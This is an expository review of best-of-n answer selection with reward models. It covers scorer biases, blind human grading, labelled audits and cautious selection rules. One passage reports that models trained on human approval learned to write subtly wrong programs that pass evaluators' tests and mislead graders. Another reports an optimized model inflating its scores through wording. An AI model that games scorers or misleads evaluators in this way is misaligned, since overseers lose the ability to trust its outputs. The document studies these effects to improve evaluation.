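The opposite test inserts an error and leaves the writing as smooth as before. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRM-BiasBench, a benchmark of such edits for testing process reward models, which score every step of a solution. GPT-4o edited the solutions, and the researchers checked that each edit had changed what it was meant to change. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two 7-billion-parameter models.

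| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Changes in style had little effect on either model's scores. Both models' scores changed a lot when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, but only the Qwen model's scores fell much on average when solutions made unfounded assumptions. Qwen's penalty was also uneven, since many of these corrupted solutions lost their whole score while many others lost almost nothing.

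Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that these models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning is too strong for a model whose score falls by 0.85 when the numbers are wrong. The Skywork model's small penalty is also more defensible than it looks. One of the edits inserts "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" into a calculation and leaves the rest unchanged, so the final answer may still be right. The Skywork model estimates a solution's chance of success, so there is little reason for its score to fall much. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step and gives the whole solution the score of its worst step, so one bad assumption should be enough for a low score.

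The paper reports conflicting results for pairing a solution with an unrelated question. According to the text, the Skywork model's score usually drops by about 0.8 and the Qwen model's score hardly changes, but in the table of averages the drops are 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen.

Other benchmarks measure how often process reward models judge individual steps correctly. On *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), the same Qwen model accepted 90.8% of the correct steps but rejected only 42.9% of the faulty ones. Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 93.0% of the faulty steps but accepted only 22.7% of the correct ones. On *PRMBench* (2025), two other models accepted more than 95% of the correct steps and rejected an average of 17% of the faulty ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* attributes such leniency partly to the training data, which contain far more correct steps than faulty ones because even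 a wrong solution often has many correct steps before its first serious error.

These percentages depend on the score threshold for counting a step as correct. Best-of-n has no such threshold, so scoring every step too generously does no harm as long as sound solutions still rank above faulty ones.

Style can also affect scores more in heavily optimized answers than in ordinary ones. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model to earn high scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the Skywork model. The trained model's average score on new competition problems rose from 0.246 to 0.641. When the researchers rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472, so 43% of the gain had depended on wording. By contrast, rephrasing ordinary solutions had barely changed the scores from the larger Skywork model.

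A score that doesn't depend on wording can still be wrong. The other 57% of the gain survived rephrasing, but it wasn't evidence of better mathematics either, because the trained model never solved more than about 4% of the problems it practised on.

This experiment involved training, but the same check would work for best-of-n. An operator could rephrase the chosen answers and some random candidates, score them all again, and compare how far each group's scores fall. The chosen answers' scores will normally fall somewhat further, because selection favours answers that the scorer happened to overrate, and rephrasing replaces some of those errors. If the difference between the groups grows with n, larger pools are supplying more answers whose wording the scorer overrates.

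### When a bias changes the choice

A scorer with a large, well-documented bias can still choose the same candidates it would choose without the bias. Suppose each score is the sum of a candidate's merit and a bonus for length. A correct answer with 120 words has a merit of 7.0, and a wrong answer with 200 words has a merit of 6.5. If the bonus is 0.5 points per 100 words, the correct answer scores higher, 7.6 to 7.5. If the bonus is 1 point per 100 words, the wrong answer scores higher, 8.5 to 8.2. The bias changes the choice only if the difference in bonus is larger than the difference in merit.

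A bonus that every candidate receives equally, such as uniform self-preference, cancels out. Gemini 2.5 Pro's strong preference for markdown makes no difference if all the candidates use markdown, but it could decide a comparison between two models with different formatting habits.

When the bonuses do differ, an answer with a clear lead usually still wins. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, edits changed 30% of the verdicts that a decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which overturned even confident verdicts. In the tests of citations, answer order, claimed majorities and tone, on about a fifth of the prompts a typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 but its verdict stayed the same. So the average change in score is a poor guide to how many choices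 change.

These results come from pairs, and the top scores can be closer together in larger pools. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best two of ten candidates differ by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and the best two of 100 by 0.36. A bias too weak to change many choices at n = 10 may therefore change more of them at n = 100.

Even when the choice changes, the new answer may be just as correct as the old one. This is common on easy questions, where most candidates are right.

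The most direct way to measure how a bias affects correctness is to put all the candidates into the same format and have the scorer choose again from each pool. Both sets of choices can then be checked against the answer key at every n of interest, since a bias may be much stronger at the top of the quality-by-rank curve than on average. Reformatting can introduce or remove errors, so the reformatted candidates need checking too.

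## People grading the chosen answers

Summaries, long explanations, written proofs and research proposals have no answer key, so researchers have to ask people whether selection improves these answers. Human graders also make errors and have their own tastes, so the value of the result depends on how the grading works.

### Designing a blind comparison

In a simple and sound design, a grader compares two answers to the same question, one that the scorer chose and one drawn at random from the same pool. The grader sees them in random order and doesn't know which one the scorer chose. If the chosen answers win clearly more than half of the comparisons, selection has improved the answers by that grader's standards.

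Comparing the chosen answers with randomly picked ones isolates the effect of selection. Suppose a model's randomly picked answers beat human-written ones 60% of the time, and its chosen answers do so 62% of the time. Selection added 2 percentage points, but someone who reported only the 62% would credit it with much more.

Graders must also see nothing that hints at the scorer's verdict, such as its comments on the answer. If they mark answers one at a time, the same person should mark all the answers to a given question, as in the translation study by Kovacs and colleagues. Otherwise, if a strict grader accepts 30% of all answers and a lenient one accepts 50%, sending the chosen answers to the lenient grader and the others to the strict one would produce a 20-point gain even if the chosen answers were no better. Graders also need enough time and expertise to check the content. If they lack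 either, they can judge only tone and layout, which the scorer may also have overrated.

Random mistakes by graders do less harm. If a grader gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whichever answer it is, then

measured gain = (1 − 2e) × true gain.

If graders make random mistakes on 10% of answers, a true gain of 20 points would measure as 16, so selection looks less effective than it is. But if graders accept wrong answers more readily when a scorer has chosen them, the measured gain can be too large.

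Small samples are a constant problem because grading is slow. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 5 points. A win rate of 55% needs 400 comparisons to be two standard errors above chance.

### Summaries and long answers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment of this kind from OpenAI. A language model wrote short summaries of Reddit posts, and each of several scorers selected the summary it scored highest out of n, with n up to 2,048. One scorer was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. The others were reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries. Hired labellers then judged the selected summaries. With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller n, and at a substantially lower level, than with any of the reward models.

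A graph in the same paper shows labellers' preference for the summaries rising and then falling during reinforcement learning against an earlier reward model, until the model's predictions run opposite to people's preferences. Because this happened under reinforcement learning, it isn't evidence of a decline under best-of-n.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs written by a model that had learned only from human-written summaries. On pairs from a model trained with human feedback, it agreed on about 50%, which is chance level. A scorer that agrees with people on ordinary answers may therefore agree with them less on better ones.

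The comparison with ROUGE somewhat favours the reward models, because OpenAI's labellers supplied both the training data and the final grades. Any preference that the reward models learned from the labellers would raise those grades too. A preference for longer summaries is a likely example. When labellers made small edits to improve summaries, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, but only 62.6% when the edit had shortened the summary. People judging the same edits preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and 76.4% when it was shorter. They may have had a weaker form of the same preference, or the shortened summaries may have lost something useful.

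In an earlier project, labellers had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The two groups' standards therefore probably didn't differ much, although their agreement could still reflect a shared taste.

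Long factual answers are harder to grade because few people know enough to check them from memory. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had their model collect references as it browsed the web so that graders could check its claims against sources. A reward model chose among up to 64 answers per question. People preferred the chosen answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Both figures compare the whole system with human writers, so neither measures the gain from selection. The references let graders check whether the cited sources support an answer, but not whether the model ignored better sources that contradict it.

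### Written proofs

Experts can usually agree on whether a proof is valid, which makes proofs a better test of correctness than summaries. Checking only the final answer is a poor substitute for grading the proof. On one set of competition problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30% when answers also needed a valid proof, while that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 8%.

These figures come from *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), which collected human verdicts on more than 5,000 AI-written proofs. The 13 graders had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, without knowing which model had written it, and gave a reason. They could also abstain, or flag a verdict as uncertain, which they did for less than 3% of the proofs.

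For the study of selection, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and then judged them itself. Dekoninck and colleagues compared four ways of choosing:

- label each proof correct or incorrect, and take any that passes
- score each proof from 0 to 7, and take one with the highest score
- compare proofs in pairs in a knockout tournament
- pair the proofs over several rounds, convert the wins into ratings, and take the proof with the highest rating

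The graders marked all eight proofs for each of 60 problems. A single proof was correct 26% of the time (about 16 of 60). Choosing by labels or scores raised this to about 36% (22 of 60), and choosing by ratings from paired comparisons raised it to 47% (28 of 60), about 3 points more than the knockout tournament. On a larger set of 134 problems, which included most of the 60, the rating method gained 17 points. Choosing by labels or scores stopped improving after five candidates, while the paired methods were still improving at eight.

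Selecting by label means picking at random among the accepted proofs, which may explain part of the difference. A later paper, *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), suggests that paired comparison has no general advantage. It compared pairwise tournaments with averaging 32 separate judgements of each proof, and neither method was consistently better across two benchmarks and two models. Using more judgements per proof improved selection up to 32 but not beyond.

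Having people grade every candidate takes more work than having them grade only the chosen ones, but it shows whether a correct proof was available, so one can calculate coverage and the selection gap. Other researchers can also test new scorers on the same pool without more human grading, and grades given before a choice cannot depend on it. For the other 92 problems in their selection study, Dekoninck and colleagues had people grade only proofs that some method had chosen.

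Dekoninck and colleagues also withheld o4-mini's lists of possible errors from graders in the selection study, to avoid bias. Graders saw these lists for most of the corpus and said the lists made them faster and more accurate. Their agreement with o4-mini didn't change significantly after the lists were introduced. In the selection study, though, o4-mini was also choosing the proofs, so a flaw it had overlooked would have been missing from the list as well.

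Two graders who marked the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. If each errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so p is about 5%. Correcting for errors at this rate changes the 26% to 23% and leaves the 47% almost unchanged, so the true gain would be about 23 points instead of 21. But most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, and two graders may overlook the same subtle error, in which case their agreement would overstate their accuracy.

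AI judges now come close to this standard on ordinary proofs. GPT-5 matched the human verdicts on 90.8% of a test set by majority vote over five attempts. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that the best cheap open-weight judges agree with the reference grades as well as frontier judges do, at 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous vote makes the accepted proofs more reliable, but a majority vote misses fewer correct ones. When selecting from a large pool, reliability usually matters more, as it does with test suites. High average agreement doesn't establish that a judge can replace people in grading chosen proofs, because those proofs may contain the errors that AI judges most often miss.

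### Wrong answers that look right

People also miss some kinds of error more often than others. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's verdicts with reference labels before and after models were trained on human approval, using standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. On programming tasks, models learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the human evaluators devised. The programs were less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for, though no one had designed the rewards to encourage any of this.

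The study concerns training, but selection can also favour persuasive mistakes that a model already makes occasionally. A reward model trained on people's judgements may learn to overrate the wrong answers that people overrate. If people with the same weakness then grade the chosen answers, their errors are correlated with the reward model's, as the errors of two automatic scorers can be.

The proof results show how much this could matter. Suppose graders reject 5% of correct proofs, and accept 5% of wrong proofs picked at random but 15% of wrong proofs chosen by a scorer. If they accept 47% of the chosen proofs, only 40% are correct, and the true gain over a random pick is about 17 points instead of the apparent 23. The 15% is invented, but an operator can measure the real rate by mixing in questions that have a secret answer key. If graders accept wrong answers more often when a scorer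 chose them than when they were picked at random, and the difference grows with n, part of the apparent gain comes from wrong answers that persuade graders.

### When the experts disagree

Research proposals are even harder to grade, because experts often disagree about which is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four of the ten recruited researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

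The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't make researchers agree more with colleagues outside the discussion. Agreement was clearly above chance only for the 65 of 353 preferences that researchers held with strong confidence afterward. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept such preferences only when the researcher's scores differed by at least 2 points. They also compared proposals written for different questions, and ended up with 92 pairs. They estimated human accuracy on these pairs at 77% by drawing each proposal's score from a researcher outside the original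 discussion. Agreement was 83% when a single other researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 pairs met that condition.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and the worst on about 41%. The 60% is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because if all 19 models had guessed independently on 92 independent pairs, the best would have averaged about 60%. This is the same winner's curse that affects best-of-n. Pure luck is less likely, however, because Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and improved by as much when it scored proposals one at a time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

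Best-of-n always compares answers to the same question, but only 18 of the benchmark's 92 pairs did, so the benchmark is only partly a test of selection. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 right. The models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were given the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Also, an operator who asked the question might well want a direct answer.

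Opus 4.6 had also filtered the proposals through several rounds of best-of-n before any researcher saw them. This probably removed many of the weak proposals that an AI judge could recognize, leaving differences that are hard for such judges to detect. Models might therefore do better on an unfiltered pool.

A selection gain here can only mean that experts prefer the chosen proposals more often than chance. A good judge can agree with an expert more than 77% of the time, the rate at which experts agree with each other, because it need not share other experts' idiosyncrasies. Suppose each pair has a consensus preference from which each expert independently departs with the same probability. If two experts agree 77% of the time, a judge that always identified the consensus would agree with each of them 87% of the time. For the unfiltered preferences before discussion, where experts agreed 53%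 of the time, the same calculation gives 62%. At that level of agreement, even perfect selection would barely show in one expert's grades, so an evaluation would need to average several experts' grades for each proposal.

Graders sometimes disagree on questions that have no consensus answer. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and classified the causes of their disagreements. About 37% involved misreadings, confusing text, unclear instructions or ignorance of earlier work, which more time and information could reduce. The researchers had about 10 minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Another 23% came from different factual expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21% of cases, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility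 differently, so which proposal was better depended on whose priorities were applied. The remaining 19% had other causes.

Experiments can settle some of the factual disagreements. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) measures skill at designing experiments by the experiments' results, not by which designs experts prefer. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments and interpreted them, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An operator could also run both the chosen proposal and a random one and compare their results. Each run in TasteVal could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The research problem was fixed in advance, so the results don't show whether a model can tell which problems are worth studying.

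## Labelled audits and more cautious selection rules

An operator who has labels for a sample of candidates can measure how accuracy changes with n for a particular model, scorer and kind of question. The operator can use the same labels to test whether a rule that relies less on the score would choose better answers.

### Auditing one system

The operator collects questions like those the system will face, generates K candidates for each, and scores them all. The operator then labels every candidate right or wrong, using an answer key, a strict test suite or human graders who can't see the scores. K must be at least the largest n under consideration.

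One such pool gives the accuracy of best-of-n at every n up to K. Rank a question's candidates from the lowest score (rank 1) to the highest (rank K), and let c_j be 1 if the candidate at rank j is right and 0 if it is wrong. Now draw n of the K candidates at random. The candidate at rank j wins if it is in the draw and the other n − 1 all come from the j − 1 candidates below it. Counting the draws in which this happens gives

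accuracy at n = Σ c_j × (j−1 choose n−1) / (K choose n), summed from j = n to j = K.

Suppose a pool has four candidates, and only the one with the second-highest score (rank 3) is right.

| n | Possible draws | Draws in which the right candidate wins | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

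With n = 2, the right candidate appears in three of the six possible pairs. It scores higher than the candidates at ranks 1 and 2 but lower than the one at rank 4, so it is selected in two of the six. With n = 4, the draw always includes the wrong candidate at the top rank, so the right one is never selected. The labels also give coverage, so the operator can calculate the selection gap at each n.

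Candidates with equal scores share their average correctness, which is the same as breaking ties at random. If the top two candidates in the example had tied, each would count as half right, and accuracy at n = 4 would be 50% instead of zero. Ties are common. In an audit by Gui and colleagues, a typical reward model gave the same score to at least two of 32 answers on 73% of questions.

A single question gives little information, so the operator averages the curve over all questions. The estimate is least precise at n = K, where each question contributes only one choice. With 400 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error there is 2.5 percentage points.

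Choosing the n with the highest measured accuracy and reporting that accuracy overstates the gain. Suppose a scorer is useless, so that true accuracy is 50% at every n, and an operator measures accuracy at eight values of n with a standard error of 2 points each. If the errors were independent, the highest of the eight measurements would average 52.8%, and the operator would report a gain of almost 3 points when there was none. In a real audit, the errors at different n are correlated because they come from the same candidates, which makes the overstatement smaller but doesn't remove it.

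The remedy is to split the questions into two halves, choose n on one half, and measure its accuracy on the other. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the labels. All the candidates for a question should stay in the same half, because otherwise that question's peculiarities would influence both the choice and the check.

### An audit of 65 pairs

Gui and colleagues audited 13 reward models on five tasks, for a total of 65 model-task pairs. They used a public dataset with 32 answers to each of about 500 questions per task. Four models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, generated the answers. The tasks covered mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following, and short Python programs from the MBPP+ benchmark.

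For each pair, they calculated how often the four top-scored answers were right and subtracted the average for all 32. A negative result means the top four were right less often than a random pick would be. Only six of the 65 pairs had a negative result, all on the Python task.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Top four compared with all 32 | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
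| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

For Eurus-7B and Skywork-Llama-8B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and then fell. For the other four, adding candidates lowered accuracy from the second one onwards. These four included Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, so large size did not prevent the decline.

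To test whether the labels could prevent the damage, Gui and colleagues split the questions in half. If the top four answers were worse than average on one half, they capped n at the value that worked best there; otherwise they kept n = 32. They then measured the effect on the other half. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gain was 3.9 points, slightly less than the 4.3 points measured with all the labels. The gains for Eurus-7B, Nemotron, InternLM2-7B and Starling-7B remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

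Across all 65 pairs, the caps raised accuracy by only 0.85 points on average, because most pairs needed no cap. To check the method, Gui and colleagues also included a deliberately crude scorer based on verbosity. The answers it scored highest were worse than average on all five tasks, so the audit can detect bad scorers outside programming too.

Comparing the top four answers with the rest predicted very well where a cap would help, with an AUROC of 0.983. Ordinary rank accuracy did about as well, at 0.972, and the difference was within the margin of error. A likely reason, based on the table, is that four of the six scorers ranked right answers below wrong ones more often than not, and the other two were barely better than chance, so the problem was noticeable without looking specifically at the top of the ranking. Both AUROCs also depend on only nine cases, out of 130, in which a cap clearly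 helped.

A scorer can still be sound on average but unreliable among the answers it scores highest, like the one in the example with polished wrong answers. This audit found no clear case of that in pools of 32 answers. The top-four comparison also indicates which values of n are at risk.

The results also depended on which model had written the programs. The four programs that Eurus-7B scored highest were right 13.0 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B had written them, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku had. With Claude 3 Haiku's programs, accuracy also fell 17.8 points from the best n to n = 32. The other five reward models in the table also did well with some models' programs and badly with others'. An operator who switches to a new model therefore has to repeat the audit, even if the scorer and the questions stay the same.

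### One label per question

Labelling 32 answers to each of 500 questions takes 16,000 labels, which is easy with an answer key but very expensive with human experts. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate the same curve from one labelled answer per question, for example from a log of past answers with users' verdicts.

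The operator generates more answers to each question and scores them, without labelling them, to find the labelled answer's rank u. The label's weight in the average is n·u^(n−1), the factor by which best-of-n changes the frequency of answers at that rank. At n = 8, the label has a weight of 3.8 if its answer is at the 90th percentile and 0.06 if it is at the median. The method doesn't require the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, which many companies don't disclose.

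At large n, nearly all the weight falls on the few labelled answers that happen to rank near the top. In an experiment with 3,973 labelled answers, the weighted labels were worth about 25 equally weighted ones at n = 256. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore add a statistical model that predicts whether an answer is right. For each question, the estimate is

m + w × (y − p),

where m is the average predicted correctness of the answers that best-of-n would choose, w is the weight of the labelled answer, y is its label (1 or 0), and p is its predicted correctness. The second term corrects the prediction wherever a label is available. On average, the estimate is right even if the predictions are poor, though good predictions make it more precise.

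Schweisthal and colleagues tested the method on grade-school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K. They had 512 answers per question from each of three small models and knew which were correct, but revealed only one label per question to the method. Two reward models scored the answers. When the estimate used the predictions alone, its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true accuracy from n = 4 onwards. The full estimate had almost no bias, but at n = 256 its intervals were still 13 to 36 percentage points wide. Even so, they were too narrow, since they contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time instead of 95%.

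With estimates this noisy, choosing the n with the highest estimate is risky. A more cautious rule is to calculate a lower confidence bound on the gain over a single answer at each n, and choose the n with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, the operator stays with n = 1. The bounds have to hold for all values of n at once, because otherwise choosing the highest one would reintroduce the winner's curse.

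The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, compared with a single answer. OASST is a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters from the OpenAssistant project, and the Skywork model has 1.7 billion.

| Model and scorer | Always n = 256 | n with the highest estimate | n with the highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST | −1.50 | −0.82 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, OASST | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
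| Gemma-2-2B, OASST | +4.23 | +4.51 | +3.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | +15.92 | +15.07 | +14.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork | +23.71 | +22.91 | +20.57 |

For Qwen3.5-4B with OASST, a single answer was best. Choosing the highest estimate led to a harmful n in 73% of runs, compared with 14% for choosing the highest lower bound. However, in the last row, the more cautious rule gave up about 3 points of a large gain.

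In theory, the lower bound leads to a harmful choice at most 5% of the time once there are enough labels. The 14% rate is higher because the confidence intervals are too narrow at large n. When Schweisthal and colleagues also allowed n = 512, the rate rose to 33%. An operator with few labels should therefore exclude very large values of n from the start.

### Weighting candidates instead of taking the top one

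An audit shows whether wrong answers are getting high scores, and the remedy so far has been a smaller n. Other selection rules keep all the candidates but give the score less influence over the choice. These rules can also help test the scorer. Since the candidates and their scores stay the same, more accurate choices may mean that plain best-of-n had been choosing answers that the scorer overrated.

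InferenceTimePessimism is the rule that Huang and colleagues designed to reach the theoretical limit set by a scorer's average error. An operator sets a number β, and the rule then works in two steps:

1. It finds a cutoff score such that the candidates' average excess over the cutoff is β, with candidates below the cutoff counting as zero.
2. It chooses a candidate at random, with a probability proportional to its excess over the cutoff.

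A large β lowers the cutoff and makes the choice almost random, while a very small β leaves only the highest-scoring candidates in play.

In the example with polished answers, β = 1.06 puts the cutoff at 3, the score of the plainly wrong answers. Each correct answer (score 5) has an excess of 2 and each polished one (score 9) has an excess of 6, so a polished answer is three times as likely to be chosen as any particular correct one. But there are 50 correct answers for every polished one, so the choice is correct 1.00/1.06 = 94% of the time. A larger pool doesn't change this proportion, but it makes the accuracy of plain best-of-n collapse.

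InferenceTimePessimism depends on the size of the scores, whereas best-of-n uses only their order. If the polished answers scored 900 instead of 9, best-of-n would be as accurate as before, but InferenceTimePessimism would do no better than a random pick at any value of β. Huang and colleagues prove their guarantees for scores within a fixed range.

In their experiments on GSM8K with OASST as the scorer, accuracy with plain best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while accuracy with InferenceTimePessimism did not fall. The table compares the two rules for answers by Phi-3-Mini, a small model, on three sets of questions. Each entry is the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer, first for plain best-of-n with 8,192 candidates and then for InferenceTimePessimism with the best β.

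| Scorer | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 → +0.9 | −5.6 → −0.7 | +3.3 → +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 → +5.6 | +7.6 → +14.3 | +15.4 → +18.4 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 → +12.0 | +25.4 → +24.5 | +41.7 → +41.5 |
| Armo-RM | +13.1 → +12.4 | +16.2 → +21.1 | +21.7 → +26.7 |

The margins of error overlap in every comparison except the one for OASST on GSM8K. Even there, the cautious rule only avoided the loss seen with best-of-n, since its own gain of 0.9% is within the margin of error of zero. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, which used its best setting while best-of-n used a fixed and very large n. Huang and colleagues think the differences are small because each answer in these tests is simply right or wrong. Their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to the limit in this case. They expect a larger advantage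 when quality is graded more finely, for example when the reasoning counts as well as the final answer.

### Tuning how far to trust the score

Soft best-of-n, a simpler way of weighting candidates, chooses each one with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so λ = 0 gives a random pick and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues introduced HedgeTune, which uses candidates of known quality to find a good λ, or a good n for ordinary best-of-n.

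HedgeTune converts the scores to ranks and looks for the setting at which a small change no longer affects true quality. For ordinary best-of-n, this is the n that solves

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, from u = 0 to u = 1.

For soft best-of-n, the best λ is the one at which quality and rank are uncorrelated among the answers the rule chooses. If higher-ranked answers are still better on average, giving the score more influence improves the outcome, and if they are worse, giving it less influence does. In the example with polished answers, soft best-of-n applied to ranks in a large pool reaches about 91% at the best λ, about 8.

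A solution of these equations can also be a minimum. If quality falls at first and recovers later, the worst n satisfies HedgeTune's equation. An operator should therefore compare quality at the solution with the quality of a single answer and with quality at the largest n available.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on a scorer they had deliberately made inaccurate. Even when only the top 5% of its scores were misleading, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ raised true quality by about 10% over plain best-of-n with roughly 50 or more candidates. They then trained small reward models on a gold model's labels, reversing a quarter of the labels for some of the models. With some of these scorers, quality rose and then fell under plain best-of-n but stayed at its peak under soft best-of-n with a tuned λ. For scorers whose choices were worse than average at every n, the best λ was zero, which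 means ignoring the scorer.

Best-of-Poisson, another option in the same work, sets the number of candidates for each question to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. The average number of candidates need not be a whole number, so an operator can adjust the strength of selection continuously with a single parameter. The method still returns the highest-scoring candidate, so it needs to be tuned as carefully as ordinary best-of-n.

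Schweisthal and colleagues point out that HedgeTune needs the true quality of every sampled candidate and gives no measure of uncertainty. With few labels, the chosen λ or n could be far from the best value without any sign of this in the output.

### Penalizing unusual answers

The rules above use only the scores. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) also use an estimate of how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model. They train a small network on typical answers from the model that generates the candidates, to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network's error is larger for answers unlike those it was trained on. They subtract the squared error, multiplied by a weight, from the reward model's score and select the candidate with the highest result. Training the network requires questions and sample answers but no labels.

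Yu and colleagues generated answers with Llama-3.2-3B and scored them with OASST. They trained the network only on GSM8K questions, then tested it also on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard). Each table entry shows the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Answers chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
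| Score alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, subtracting the penalty limited the drop in accuracy at large n and also raised the highest accuracy. That maximum was 3.3 points above the best result with the score alone, so plain best-of-n would not have matched it at any n.

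In the last row, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the score was nearly as good as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks. Much of the improvement therefore came from a preference for typical answers, which are more often right when a model is fairly reliable. Majority voting works for the same reason. On BIG-Bench Hard, the score made the choices much worse at large n. An accuracy of 1.7% is so low that many of the chosen answers may have lacked a final answer that the grading program could recognize. If so, the penalty worked partly by filtering out malformed answers.

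One comparison suggests that the penalty detects something specific to the reward model. Yu and colleagues also trained a network to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation. With a penalty weight of 0.8 in both cases, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 74.9% with the random network and 81.0% with the reward model's representation. But a random network may be worse at telling typical answers from unusual ones, so this doesn't prove that the scorer had overrated the penalized answers.

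In the work of Huang, Schweisthal and their colleagues, the clearest declines on GSM8K also came with OASST. Yu and colleagues saw a rise and fall with two small Skywork models too, but a somewhat larger Skywork model produced the gains of 16 and 24 points at n = 256 in the table above. The evidence that best-of-n eventually does harm on grade-school mathematics therefore comes mainly from a few small reward models and is of little use for judging stronger ones.

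### Setting the caution without labels

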